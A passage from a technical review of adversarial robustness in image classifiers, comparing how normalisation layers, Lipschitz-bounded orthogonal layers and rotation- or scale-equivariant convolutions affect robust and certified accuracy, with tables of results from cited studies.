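Networks with normalisation scored 10 to 15 points lower on CIFAR-10 and 9 to 11 points lower on ImageNet, and the gap did not tend to widen with depth. It should widen if the exponential growth in random networks persisted after training.

Depth had a similar effect with and without normalisation. Robust accuracy fell sharply between 11 and 13 layers and then stayed level or recovered slightly. VGG-13 has one more layer than VGG-11 in each of the first two stages, while VGG-16 and VGG-19 add layers only to the later stages. The position of the extra layers may therefore matter more than their number, though two datasets are not enough to establish this.

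Galloway and colleagues found the opposite trend in fully connected MNIST networks without normalisation, whose robustness increased with depth. These networks had 384 units per layer and were trained for 40 epochs, compared with 10 for the normalised ones.

Galloway and colleagues used modest attacks, which they do not present as a formal security evaluation. Their l2 attack clearly missed many perturbations that would have fooled the network. Its budget allowed every change that the l-infinity budget allowed, yet in one CIFAR-10 test the eight-layer network scored 65.6% against it and 52.9% against the l-infinity attack. The l-infinity results are more reliable, since doubling the number of steps and halving their size lowered the accuracy of the normalised VGG-16 by only 0.4 points.

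To check for gradient masking, they also transferred perturbations between ImageNet networks. With perturbations computed on a normalised VGG-11, VGG-13 had a top-1 accuracy of 58.2% without normalisation and 45.0% with it. With perturbations from an unnormalised VGG-11, the accuracies were 37.8% and 42.9% respectively. In both cases, the VGG-13 that matched the source network in normalisation was less accurate, so this test does not show that normalised networks are more vulnerable in general.

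### Layer, group and instance normalisation

Other normalisation layers calculate their statistics from a single image, both in training and at test time. Layer normalisation uses all channels together, group normalisation uses groups of channels, and instance normalisation treats each channel separately. *Batch Normalization Increases Adversarial Vulnerability and Decreases Adversarial Transferability* (Benz, Zhang and Kweon, 2020) compared them under standard training. Each table cell gives clean accuracy followed by robust accuracy under PGD with an l2 budget of 0.25, in per cent.

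| Normalisation | VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.9 / 34.0 | 92.2 / 29.2 | 71.6 / 28.0 |
| Batch | 93.7 / 28.6 | 95.6 / 9.2 | 76.5 / 19.5 |
| Layer | 92.5 / 28.9 | 90.4 / 7.2 | 71.1 / 17.4 |
| Group | 92.8 / 26.7 | 92.6 / 6.4 | 74.7 / 20.3 |
| Instance | 90.7 / 13.4 | 93.4 / 10.8 | 68.0 / 13.7 |

Batch, layer, group and instance normalisation all lowered robust accuracy. Only batch normalisation stores statistics, so stored statistics cannot fully explain the effect. Awais, Shamshad and Bae (2020), in *Towards an Adversarially Robust Normalization Approach*, had attributed batch normalisation's added vulnerability to these statistics, because adversarial images shift the values that enter the layer and make the stored averages inaccurate. The added vulnerability disappeared when they used the statistics of the test batch instead.

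The amplification of weak channels is not a complete explanation either. Layer normalisation divides all channels of an image by the same number, so this division cannot strengthen a weak channel relative to the others. Instance normalisation can, and it gave the lowest robust accuracy in two of the three columns. But Benz and colleagues suspect that its accuracy was low because it removes style information, such as colour, which small perturbations can hardly change.

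*On the Importance of Gaussianizing Representations* (2025) proposed a layer that also makes the distribution of each unit's values more Gaussian. Networks with this layer were generally more robust to random noise than those with batch normalisation, but this is weak evidence that they resist adversarial attacks.

### Non-robust features

Benz and colleagues argue that normalisation makes a network rely more on non-robust features. A feature here is any function of the image that correlates with the correct class. It is non-robust if a perturbation within the budget can destroy that correlation. A faint texture typical of cats is one example. Such features improve clean accuracy but are easy for an attacker to change.

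One test of this idea used an artificial dataset in which only non-robust features predicted the label. A ResNet-18 without normalisation stayed at 10% accuracy, no better than guessing, while one with batch normalisation began to learn after about 25 epochs. In another dataset, the robust features of each image pointed to one class and the non-robust features to another. The normalised network first followed the robust features, with an accuracy of about 80%, and later switched to the non-robust ones. The unnormalised network followed the robust features throughout.

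In these experiments, normalisation helped the network learn fragile features, but possibly only because it makes difficult training tasks easier. Benz and colleagues consider the two effects closely linked. They also measured how similar the input gradient at an image is to the gradient at a nearby point. Normalisation clearly lowered this similarity under standard training, while extra depth lowered it only slightly.

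### Trainability and clean accuracy

The main argument for keeping batch normalisation is that many deep networks do not train without it. Galloway and colleagues could not train unnormalised VGG networks with more than 13 layers on CIFAR-10 or more than eight on SVHN, so they had no unnormalised networks for comparison at greater depths. Where both versions train, they may need different learning rates or numbers of epochs, which can also affect robustness.

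For residual networks, a suitable initialisation can provide much of this benefit instead. De and Smith trained deep residual networks without normalisation by initialising the residual branches to be small. Galloway and colleagues used a similar scheme, Fixup, in a 28-layer wide ResNet with only one batch normalisation layer. On CIFAR-10, this network had a clean accuracy of 94.6% and a robust accuracy of 20.3%, compared with 95.9% and 14.9% for the fully normalised version. A deep network can therefore be trained without losing as much robustness as it does with full batch normalisation.

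Higher clean accuracy is another possible confounder, since Su and colleagues found that more accurate ImageNet models tend to be less robust. It cannot explain all of the difference, because normalisation also reduced robustness where clean accuracy did not rise. In a small fully connected network on MNIST, adding one batch normalisation layer left clean accuracy at about 97.9% but cut robust accuracy from 66.7% to 22.9%. On ImageNet, layer normalisation slightly lowered ResNet-50's clean accuracy and lowered its robust accuracy by more than 10 points. Matching networks by clean accuracy could hide part of the effect if normalisation raises accuracy by using non-robust features.

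Weight decay, which penalises large weights during training, recovered much of the lost robustness in the MNIST experiments. On images enlarged to 56 pixels per side, it raised robust accuracy from 8.6% to 66.2% in the normalised network and from 53.2% to 87.9% in the unnormalised one. The unnormalised network also reached 87.9% on images 84 pixels wide. Galloway and colleagues conclude that vulnerability need not increase with input size, contrary to the theory of Simon-Gabriel and colleagues.

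### Separate statistics for clean and adversarial images

Adversarial training poses a different problem for batch normalisation when batches contain both clean and adversarial images. Xie and Yuille (2019), in *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, trained a ResNet-152 on ImageNet with perturbations of up to 16/255. With mixed batches, the network's robust accuracy against a 2,000-step PGD attack was 20.9%. Training on adversarial images alone raised it to 39.2%.

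They attribute the difference to the batch statistics. Adversarial images produced larger means and variances inside the network than clean ones, so averages over a mixed batch fit neither group. For example, if a channel has mean 0 and variance 1 on clean images, and mean 1 and variance 4 on adversarial images, an equal mixture has variance 2.75, which gives every image a gain of 0.60 (for γ = 1). Separate statistics would give a gain of 1 for clean images and 0.5 for adversarial ones.

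Xie and Yuille therefore gave the network two sets of batch normalisation layers, one for each kind of image, but used the same filters for both. They also tried group normalisation, which needs no batch statistics.

| Training images | Normalisation | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial only | Batch | 62.3% | 39.2% |
| Both | Batch, separate statistics | 64.4% | 38.3% |
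| Both | Group | 67.5% | 39.0% |

Both remedies restored almost all of the robustness lost through mixing. But separate statistics require choosing which set to use at test time, without knowing whether an image is adversarial. The table uses the adversarial statistics for all images. With the clean statistics, clean accuracy was 79.3%, about the same as after standard training. Group normalisation avoids this choice and had the highest clean accuracy of the three.

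A mismatch between training and testing also reduced robust accuracy. When Xie and Yuille trained only on adversarial images but used the stored statistics during the last ten epochs, robust accuracy rose from 39.2% to 42.2%. They then used this change to train much deeper ResNets. As in the denoising experiments of Xie and colleagues, each attack targeted one randomly chosen wrong class, so these figures probably overstate robustness. The problem with mixed batches did not occur at 8/255, and other researchers did not find it on small datasets such as CIFAR-10.

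Normalisation seems to matter much less when the training batches contain no clean images. Benz and colleagues found that batch normalisation had no effect on the robust accuracy of a ResNet-18 trained only on adversarial CIFAR-10 images. They attribute this to adversarial training, which discourages non-robust features regardless of the normalisation used.

Retraining the normalisation layers is not always enough to make a network robust. Xie and Yuille kept the filters from standard training and fine-tuned only the batch normalisation layers on adversarial images, which left robust accuracy at 0%. Zeise and Vlaar (2025) nevertheless argue in *BatchNorm Layers have an Outsized Effect on Adversarial Robustness* that how these layers are trained matters far more than their size suggests. The layers typically hold less than 0.2% of a network's parameters, according to Vlaar.

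### Adversarial training without normalisation

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Removing Batch Normalization Boosts Adversarial Training*, removed the batch normalisation layers. Their method, NoFrost (normaliser-free robust training), trains on both clean and adversarial images and builds on earlier normaliser-free networks, which train well without batch statistics. The network processes each image independently, so clean and adversarial images cannot distort each other's statistics.

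With this method, a ResNet-50 reached 74.06% clean accuracy on ImageNet, only 2 points below standard training. Wang and colleagues report that the network was also robust, and that adversarial training with batch normalisation reduced clean accuracy more. A small loss of clean accuracy is not impressive by itself, because giving the adversarial images less weight in training also reduces the loss. Their explanation is plausible given the results of Xie and Yuille, but group normalisation solved the same problem in that study. The benefit may therefore come from avoiding shared batch statistics, which does not require removing normalisation.

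## Layers whose gain is bounded by construction

Building every layer so that its gain cannot exceed 1 directly limits how much a perturbation can grow, whereas normalisation and skip connections change how a network trains without setting such a limit. The product bound for the whole network is then also 1 at any depth, and one forward pass is enough to prove that no perturbation below a certain size can change a prediction. However, the constraint lowers clean accuracy, and gains below 1 compound, so the signal can become very weak in a deep network.

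### From a margin to a guaranteed distance

The guaranteed safe distance for a prediction with margin M is M/(√2 · K), where K is the Lipschitz constant of the scores in the l2 norm. The factor √2 comes from the worst case, in which a perturbation δ lowers the top score and raises a rival's by K‖δ‖/√2 each. With K = 1, the prediction is safe from every perturbation with

‖δ‖ < M/√2.

For example, scores of 1.3, 0.9 and 0.2 have a margin of 0.4 and a certified radius of 0.283, just over 72/255. The image is certified at the radii of 36/255 and 72/255 that most papers use, but not at 108/255, which requires a margin of 0.6. The certificate proves only that the prediction is stable, so certified accuracy excludes images that the network misclassifies.

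An ordinary network can have a much larger margin than a Lipschitz-bounded one and still be easier to fool. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) compares two such networks on one CIFAR-10 image. A ResNet-56 had a margin of 10.2, but a perturbation with an l2 norm of about 0.07 was enough to eliminate it. A network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 had a margin of only 0.34, which guarantees that no perturbation with an l2 norm below 0.24 can change its prediction.

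These radii are small. An l2 perturbation of 36/255 spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image changes each value by 0.65/255. The usual l-infinity budget of 8/255 allows perturbations with an l2 norm about twelve times as large.

### Penalising and rescaling the weights

Cisse and colleagues introduced the least strict of these methods in *Parseval Networks* (2017). A square matrix W is orthogonal if WᵀW = I. It rotates or reflects its input without changing any length, so all its singular values are 1. Parseval training adds a penalty to the loss for departing from this condition:

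(β/2) ‖WᵀW − I‖²,

where the norm is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. Brau and colleagues point out that a gradient step on this penalty, with β and the step size both ½, is also a step of a classical method for making matrices orthogonal. It changes each singular value s to

s(3 − s²)/2.

Four correction steps raise a singular value of 0.5 to 0.69, 0.87, 0.98 and then 0.999. But every training step on the classification loss can push the weights away from orthogonality, and running more than a few correction steps in between would take too much computation. The layers' Lipschitz constants therefore end up close to 1 but can exceed it. Any excess multiplies across layers, so a constant of 1.05 per layer gives a bound of about 7 for 40 layers, which makes every certified radius seven times smaller.

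Parseval networks were about as accurate as ordinary networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN and more robust to attack, according to *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025). The original tests predate AutoAttack, so they are weaker evidence than a certificate.

Spectral normalisation, which Miyato and colleagues introduced in 2018, divides a layer's weights by their largest singular value. This brings the layer's maximum gain down to 1, but it also shrinks every other direction by the same factor. For example, singular values of 3, 1 and 0.3 become 1, 0.33 and 0.1. If ten such layers each shrink the same part of the signal to a third, that part becomes about 59,000 times smaller.

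The power method approaches the largest singular value from below, so stopping early underestimates it and makes the certified radius too large. An underestimate of 3% in each of 20 layers makes the radius 1.8 times its correct value. Brau and colleagues recommend methods that approach the singular value from above. They also report that researchers found flaws in the reference program for GloRo, a well-known certification method. The program certified a network on 98.42% of MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, but attacks within that radius succeeded more often than would be possible if the certificates were correct.

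### A skew-orthogonal convolution, step by step

Orthogonal layers avoid the uneven shrinking of spectral normalisation because all their singular values are 1. Making a convolution's small filter orthogonal does not guarantee that the whole convolution is orthogonal. For example, a one-dimensional filter with two weights of 0.71 has norm 1, but it enlarges a constant signal by a factor of 1.41 because the two weights add at every position. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, prove that a convolution on a single channel with wrap-around edges preserves all distances only if it has exactly one non-zero weight, equal to 1 or −1. Such a filter can only shift the image or reverse its sign, so a useful orthogonal convolution has to mix channels.

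Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Skew Orthogonal Convolutions*, construct one from a property of matrices. A matrix A is skew-symmetric if Aᵀ = −A. Its exponential,

exp(A) = I + A + A²/2! + A³/3! + …,

is always orthogonal, because exp(A)ᵀ exp(A) = exp(−A) exp(A) = I. In two dimensions, A has entries t and −t off the diagonal, and its exponential is a rotation by the angle t. The layer computes the same series with convolutions:

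1. It starts with an unconstrained filter M. It flips M horizontally and vertically, swaps the input and output channels, and subtracts the result from M. The large matrix of the new filter L is skew-symmetric.
2. It divides L by an upper limit on its gain and rescales it, so that the gain of a 3×3 filter is at most 2.1.
3. It convolves the input X with L, convolves the result with L again, and so on. It divides the result after j convolutions by j! and adds all the terms to X.
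4. It stops after six terms during training and after twelve during evaluation, counting X as the first term.

To change the number of channels, the layer adds channels of zeros at the start or drops channels at the end. To halve the grid's width and height, it first rearranges each 2×2 block of pixels into four channels, which loses no information.

With k terms, the error is at most ‖J‖ᵏ/k!, where J is the matrix of L. The largest ‖J‖ that Singla and Feizi measured was below 1.8, so the error is at most about 0.05 with six terms and 0.0000024 with twelve. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, object that truncating the series can push a layer's gain above 1. With twelve terms, however, even 40 such layers could raise the bound by only about 0.01%. These layers are slow because each one has to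 apply its filter repeatedly, even at test time.

### Other ways to meet the bound

The Cayley layer of Trockman and Kolter also starts from a skew-symmetric matrix A, but computes

(I − A)(I + A)⁻¹.

The eigenvalues of A are imaginary numbers ia, and (1 − ia)/(1 + ia) always has magnitude 1, so the result is orthogonal. Computing it does not require an infinite series. For a convolution, the layer applies this formula to the small matrix at each spatial frequency, which requires a Fourier transform and one matrix inversion per frequency.

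Lai and colleagues reduce this cost with the block reflector

I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ,

where V has fewer columns than rows. The layer reverses the part of the signal that lies in the space spanned by V's columns and leaves the rest unchanged, like a mirror. It therefore preserves every length, and the matrix to be inverted is smaller. A single reflector cannot represent every orthogonal matrix, but a deep network combines many of them. Lai and colleagues also found that a competing layer, LOT, can fail to become orthogonal. It relies on an iterative method that still had not converged after 50 iterations from a common random initialisation.

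Other layers guarantee a gain of at most 1 without being exactly orthogonal. Prach and Lampert's almost-orthogonal layer (AOL) multiplies column i of a weight matrix W by

(Σⱼ |WᵀW|ᵢⱼ)^(−1/2).

If the columns are already perpendicular, the formula scales each one to length 1, and the layer is orthogonal. Two columns of length 1 at an angle of 45° have singular values of 1.31 and 0.54. The formula multiplies both columns by 0.77, which reduces the singular values to 1 and 0.41. The calculation is quick and always bounds the gain, but it shrinks some directions when the columns are not perpendicular. Hu and colleagues note that these layers become nearly orthogonal by the end of training.

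Convex potential layers (CPL) have the same form as the non-expansive blocks of Sherry and colleagues and use the longest step that the guarantee allows. A variant, SLL, replaces CPL's spectral norm with a rescaling similar to AOL's.

### How deep bounded networks lose their signal

If each layer typically passes on 90% of a signal, 40 layers pass on only 1.5%. Gradients shrink the same way during backpropagation, so the early layers learn slowly. Li, Haque and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing Gradient Attenuation in Lipschitz Constrained Convolutional Networks*, regarded this as a key obstacle to training Lipschitz-constrained networks and designed BCOP, an early form of orthogonal convolution, to avoid it.

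Orthogonal weights alone do not solve the problem, because they cannot grow to make up for the signal that ReLU removes, as the larger weights of He initialisation do. In a wide random network, the signal and the margins become about 1,000 times smaller over 20 layers. Rescaling the final scores would not help, because it would increase the Lipschitz constant by the same factor as the margins. The actual distance to a wrong answer may not have shrunk, but the margins are now too small to guarantee that distance.

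Anil, Lucas and Grosse proposed GroupSort, a nonlinear activation function that preserves length, in *Sorting out Lipschitz function approximation* (2018). It sorts the values within groups of units. MaxMin, the version with groups of two, turns both (3, −2) and (−2, 3) into (3, −2), whereas ReLU would set the −2 to zero. Near any input without ties, sorting only changes the order of the values, so it preserves the length of both signals and gradients.

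The absolute value |x| shows how ReLU reduces the slope a bounded network can achieve. If the first layer computes x/√2 and −x/√2, MaxMin puts the larger value first, giving |x|/√2 and −|x|/√2, and a second layer with weights 1/√2 and −1/√2 returns exactly |x|. ReLU instead sets one of the two values to zero, so a second layer of norm 1 can return at most |x|/2. Each further absolute value computed this way would halve the slope again.

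A skip connection also avoids this loss, because a convex potential layer with a single weight of −1 computes x + 2·ReLU(−x), which equals |x|. *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets* (Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb, 2025) proves more generally that residual networks with ReLU and a Lipschitz constant of 1 can approximate any single-output function with the same constant on a bounded region. No such result exists yet for networks with several outputs, such as classifiers with one score per class.

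Pooling can also shrink the signal. Averaging a 2×2 window of ones returns 1, although the window's l2 norm is 2. LipNeXt and the block reflector network for ImageNet therefore use l2 pooling, which returns the norm of each window.

### Training for larger margins

Even a network that preserves its signal needs a suitable training loss to produce useful certificates. One common method subtracts a fixed amount from the true class's score before calculating the cross-entropy, so that score has to exceed every other class's by more than that amount. For a target radius ε, the natural choice is √2ε, which is about 0.2 when ε = 36/255.

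Bounded networks cannot give every image a large margin, because their scores can change only so fast between images of different classes. In one experiment by Lai and colleagues, no training image had a margin above 2, even when they increased the reward for large margins. Their logit annealing loss therefore spends little effort on images that are already safe:

−T(1 − p)^β log p,

where p is the probability of the true class after the subtraction and T is a constant. With β = 5, the factor (1 − p)^β is 0.03 at p = 0.5 and 0.00001 at p = 0.9. In a ten-layer network on CIFAR-10, this loss raised certified accuracy at 108/255 from 29.2% to 32.6% and lowered clean accuracy from 77.5% to 76.9%, compared with cross-entropy.

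### Certified accuracy at different depths

If the multiplication of gains across layers were the only obstacle to robust deep networks, networks with bounded layer gains should keep their certified accuracy as depth increases. Singla and Feizi tested this with plain networks of 5 to 40 orthogonal convolutions and MaxMin activations. The table lists clean accuracy, then certified accuracy at an l2 radius of 36/255, both in per cent on CIFAR-10.

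| Convolutions | BCOP | Skew-orthogonal |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 74.4 / 58.0 | 75.8 / 59.2 |
| 10 | 74.5 / 58.5 | 76.5 / 60.8 |
| 20 | 69.8 / 52.1 | 76.4 / 61.9 |
| 30 | 64.1 / 43.4 | 74.5 / 59.0 |
| 40 | 60.2 / 38.9 | 71.6 / 54.4 |

Adding layers improved robustness slightly up to 20 layers with skew-orthogonal convolutions and up to 10 with BCOP, then reduced it. Both designs hold the gain of every layer at about 1, so perturbations growing from layer to layer cannot explain the decline. Clean accuracy fell too, so the deeper networks were probably harder to train, even though their layers preserve gradient norms.

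Skip connections could make training easier, but the usual bound for a residual block, 1 plus the gain of the branch, can be far too high for a useful certificate. If the branch returns −0.5 times its input, for example, the block halves its input but the bound is 1.5. Hu, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet*, solved this by removing the activation from the branch. Their linear residual block computes

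x + Conv(x),

which is itself a single convolution. The power method can therefore estimate its gain directly, and a MaxMin activation follows the block. The resulting network is called LiResNet.

LiResNet uses GloRo to limit its gain during training instead of fixing each layer's gain at 1. GloRo calculates the product of the layers' gains and adds an artificial class whose score is the highest that any rival class could reach within the chosen radius. Training the network to beat this score both increases its margins and limits its gain. Hu and colleagues modified the loss to push back all rival classes at once, because the closest rival often changed from one epoch to the next.

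They then compared three architectures of the same width with this training method. The table shows certified accuracy at 36/255.

| Blocks | Plain, CIFAR-10 | ResNet, CIFAR-10 | LiResNet, CIFAR-10 | Plain, CIFAR-100 | ResNet, CIFAR-100 | LiResNet, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 64.0% | 60.3% | 65.5% | 36.5% | 33.5% | 37.2% |
| 12 | 59.2% | 60.0% | 66.3% | 35.0% | 33.5% | 37.8% |
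| 18 | did not train | 60.1% | 66.6% | did not train | 33.6% | 38.0% |

Only LiResNet improved with depth, and tripling the number of blocks gained about one point. A linear residual block can represent the same functions as an ordinary convolution, so its advantage over the plain network must come from easier training. The ordinary ResNets trained at every depth but had lower certified accuracy, probably in part because their bound is looser. *Scaling-up Diverse Orthogonal Convolutional Networks with a Paraunitary Framework* (2021) also reports that deep orthogonal networks need skip connections, although their layers already preserve the gradient.

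Newer orthogonal layers tolerate depth better, but extra depth still helps little. On CIFAR-100, Lai and colleagues used 5, 10, 15 and 20 block reflector convolutions and obtained certified accuracies of 36.2%, 36.7%, 36.6% and 36.5% at a radius of 36/255.

LipNeXt extends the comparison to 128 layers. It keeps its weight matrices orthogonal by multiplying them at each training step by the exponential of a small skew-symmetric matrix. Because the steps are small, a few terms of the exponential's power series usually suffice, and once per epoch the method resets each matrix to the nearest orthogonal one. Instead of learned convolutions, LipNeXt shifts some channels by one pixel and mixes channels with orthogonal matrices, so its results may not carry over exactly to CNNs. Hu and colleagues trained it on 400 ImageNet classes and measured certified accuracy at an l2 radius of 1.

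| Layers | Clean, width 2,048 | Certified, width 2,048 | Clean, 1 billion parameters | Certified, 1 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 30.7% | 22.4% | 49.5% | 28.6% |
| 16 | 43.5% | 24.7% | 50.4% | 29.2% |
| 32 | 45.8% | 26.2% | 51.7% | 30.0% |
| 64 | 47.0% | 26.9% | 51.2% | 29.6% |
| 128 | 47.5% | 26.8% | 50.1% | 28.9% |

At constant width, most of the gain was reached by 32 layers, but extra layers also add parameters. With the total held at a billion parameters, certified accuracy varied by only 1.4 points across a sixteenfold range of depths. Depth itself therefore has little effect on certified accuracy in this design, and much of the gain at constant width probably came from the added parameters.

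### Current results and their cost in clean accuracy

Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 has risen by more than ten points since the first Cayley networks. The table lists results from Hu and colleagues' LipNeXt paper for networks trained without extra images, with all radii in l2.

| Network | Parameters | Clean | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cayley | 21 million | 74.6% | 61.4% | 32.1% |
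| Skew-orthogonal, 20 layers | 27 million | 76.3% | 62.6% | 36.0% |
| Convex potential (CPL) | 236 million | 78.5% | 64.4% | 33.0% |
| Almost-orthogonal (AOL) | 136 million | 71.6% | 64.0% | 49.0% |
| LiResNet | 83 million | 81.0% | 69.8% | 42.9% |
| Block reflector | 68 million | 81.6% | 70.6% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt, smaller | 64 million | 81.5% | 71.2% | 45.9% |
| LipNeXt, larger | 256 million | 85.0% | 73.2% | 43.3% |

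AOL has the highest certified accuracy at 108/255 but the lowest clean accuracy. The larger LipNeXt has higher clean accuracy than the smaller one but lower certified accuracy at 108/255. Hu and colleagues attribute this drop to overfitting on a small dataset.

The table does not compare the layer types fairly, because the networks also differ in size, architecture and loss. Lai and colleagues put seven kinds of layer into the same architecture and trained all the networks with extra images from a generative model. Certified accuracy at 36/255 ranged only from 76.4% to 78.3%. Because of memory limits, they used only two layers with LOT and six with Cayley, but twelve with the block reflector. Even so, the Cayley network was only 0.6 points behind the block reflector network.

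Generated images helped more than the choice of layer. With them, a LipNeXt with 512 million parameters reached 92.7% clean accuracy and 81.7% certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255. An ordinary ResNet-50 reached 95.5% clean accuracy in Singla and Feizi's tests without generated images, so the remaining loss of accuracy on CIFAR-10 is small at this radius. But the same LipNeXt's certified accuracy fell to 55.8% at 108/255.

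The loss of accuracy is much larger on ImageNet. LiResNet was the first network with a deterministic certificate there, with 45.6% clean and 35.0% certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255. The block reflector network raised these figures to 49.3% and 37.6%, or to 52.3% and 40.7% with generated images. A LipNeXt with two billion parameters reached 57.0% and 41.2% without generated images, but its clean accuracy is still almost 20 points below the roughly 76% of an ordinary ResNet-50. At a radius of 1, or about 0.66/255 per value on an image of 224 by 224 pixels, another LipNeXt of the same size had 41.0% clean and 22.4% certified accuracy.

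Certificates also underestimate robustness, increasingly so at larger radii. On CIFAR-10, Lai and colleagues measured the accuracy of a smaller block reflector network under AutoAttack with the same l2 budgets:

| l2 radius | Certified accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| 36/255 | 69.9% | 76.1% |
| 72/255 | 55.3% | 69.7% |
| 108/255 | 40.4% | 62.6% |

The true robust accuracy lies between the two figures. Part of the gap at 108/255 probably exists because the certificate assumes the margin falls at the maximum rate in the worst direction, while the network's actual scores change more slowly.

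This robustness does not extend to l-infinity perturbations of the usual size, 8/255. Under AutoAttack, the larger block reflector network kept 68.8% accuracy at 2/255 but only 21.0% at 8/255. The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues kept 44% at 8/255, and Brau and colleagues report 74% for the best adversarially trained network, which was trained on 300 million generated images. Methods designed to certify l-infinity robustness reach about 35% certified accuracy at 8/255, but their clean accuracy is only about 50%.

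## Convolutions constrained by symmetry

Layers with bounded gain limit how much any change to an image can grow. A symmetry constraint makes a network respond in a matching way to rotated or resized versions of an image, but it does not bound the gain, since doubling all of a layer's weights doubles its gain and leaves the symmetry intact. Even so, in one set of experiments such networks were far more robust than plain CNNs after standard training, and adding layers made them more robust. These results call for caution because the theory behind them does not predict greater robustness and the published details do not establish how strong the attacks were.

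### Rotating the filters

An ordinary convolution is equivariant to shifts: moving the image moves its feature maps by the same amount. Rotation has no such simple effect. A filter that detects a bright left edge does not respond to the same edge after a quarter turn, so the network has to learn another filter for it. Group convolution, which Cohen and Welling introduced in 2016, supplies the other filters automatically. For rotations by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, it works as follows:

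1. The first layer applies each learned filter in all four orientations, which produces four feature maps called orientation channels.
2. If the image turns by 90 degrees, each map turns by 90 degrees and moves to the next orientation channel.
3. A filter in the next layer has a separate slice for each incoming orientation channel. To rotate the filter, the layer turns every slice and moves it on by one orientation.
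4. Near the end, the network takes the maximum or average over the four orientations at each position. Averaging over all positions then gives the same result for all four rotations of an image.

Suppose a 2×2 filter has weights of 1 in its left column and −1 in its right column. On a patch with ones on the left and zeros on the right, the filter outputs 2 and its three rotated copies output 0 after ReLU, so the responses in clockwise order are (2, 0, 0, 0). Rotating the patch a quarter turn clockwise changes them to (0, 2, 0, 0), but the maximum is still 2.

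The rotated copies of a filter share its weights, so a 3×3 layer with 16 learned filters and 64 input channels has 64 output channels but only 9,216 weights, a quarter of the number in an ordinary layer of that width. A symmetric network with as many weights as an ordinary one has twice as many channels. An experimenter can therefore match the two networks in width or parameter count, but not both.

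Training an ordinary CNN on rotated images can teach it similar behaviour, but *Sample Efficient Semantic Segmentation using Rotation Equivariant Convolutional Networks* (2018) points out that equivariance on the training images may not carry over to new ones. Group convolution guarantees equivariance for every image, though only for quarter turns.

### Scale branches and the parallel and cascaded designs

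*Bridging Symmetry and Robustness* (Wang, Uddin and colleagues, 2025) combines rotation-equivariant layers with a branch for changes of scale. The scale branch applies the same filters to several resized copies of the image, brings the feature maps back to a common size, and stacks or averages them. A large and a small picture of the same object should then produce similar features in different scale channels.

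This symmetry is only approximate, because shrinking an image discards detail. Unlike the four rotations, a finite set of scales is also incomplete. For example, a set with factors of 0.5, 1 and 2 would also need a factor of 4 to match the features of an image to those of a version twice as large.

Wang and colleagues built their designs from CNNs with 4 or 10 convolutional layers:

- The parallel design replaces the first convolution with an ordinary branch and a rotation branch side by side. One version adds a scale branch. The network stacks the branches' outputs and passes them to ordinary layers.
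- The weighted design has all three branches but adds their outputs together with learned weights.
- The cascaded design applies the different kinds of layer one after another. The paper gives more than one order for them.
- In the fully equivariant design, every convolution is rotation-equivariant.

Only the fully equivariant design can preserve the symmetry throughout the network, because the ordinary layers in the other designs can process a rotated image quite differently from the original.

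### Results at 4 and 10 layers

Wang and colleagues used standard training and attacked the networks with FGSM and PGD. The table shows percentage accuracy on CIFAR-10, first under FGSM and then under PGD. The figures for the plain networks come from their conference slides.

| Network | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, 4 layers | 29.3 / 3.0 | 18.5 / 0.0 | 15.4 / 0.0 |
| Plain, 10 layers | 33.2 / 11.0 | 18.6 / 0.1 | 12.9 / 0.0 |
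| Fully equivariant, 4 layers | 65.7 / 52.2 | 47.1 / 15.9 | 38.0 / 7.0 |
| Fully equivariant, 10 layers | 73.0 / 65.0 | 60.2 / 37.8 | 44.9 / 12.5 |

At an epsilon of 0.03, the 10-layer equivariant network still had a PGD accuracy of 52.37%. It also did better than the 4-layer network on CIFAR-100, though at an epsilon of 0.10 its PGD accuracy was only 4.08%, compared with 2.39% for the shallower network.

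Wang and colleagues contrast this benefit with standard CNNs, which they say often become more vulnerable with depth. But their own plain networks also became more accurate under PGD as depth increased, from 3.0% to 11.0% at the smallest budget. Greater depth may have just made both kinds of network more accurate on clean images. The paper's text and tables don't include the clean accuracies needed to check this.

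The parallel design with rotation and scale branches was the most robust of the partly symmetric networks at both depths. With 10 layers and an epsilon of 0.01, it reached 64.82% accuracy under PGD on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100 it reached 29.62%, compared with 24.72% with only the rotation branch, 21.34% with only the scale branch, and 2.49% for the plain network.

Two of these results fit poorly with the idea that symmetry itself produces the robustness. The parallel network has symmetric filters only in its first layer, yet at a budget of 0.01 it matched the network with ten symmetric layers, even though Wang and colleagues argue that the benefit compounds from layer to layer. The 10-layer weighted network contains the same three branches as the parallel one, but at the larger budgets its accuracy fell below 15% under FGSM and almost to zero under PGD. The 10-layer cascaded network did about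 as badly. Wang and colleagues attribute the weighted network's poor results to its learned weights and the cascaded network's to redundant features, but report no test of either explanation.

### What symmetry implies about gradients

The set of all transformed versions of an image is its orbit. For the four rotations, an orbit consists of four images. The first theorem of Wang and colleagues states that the gradient of the margin has the same norm everywhere on an orbit. This is easy to check for a score f that does not change when R rotates the image. Differentiating f(Rx) = f(x) gives

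Rᵀ ∇f(Rx) = ∇f(x).

A quarter turn only rearranges pixels, so the two gradients contain the same entries in a different order and have equal l1 and l2 norms. The theorem assumes an orthogonal transformation, but that does not guarantee equal l1 norms, which matter for l-infinity attacks. For example, rotating the vector (1, 0) by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71) and raises its l1 norm from 1 to 1.41.

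Equal gradients need not be small. The function

f(x) = sin(k‖x‖)

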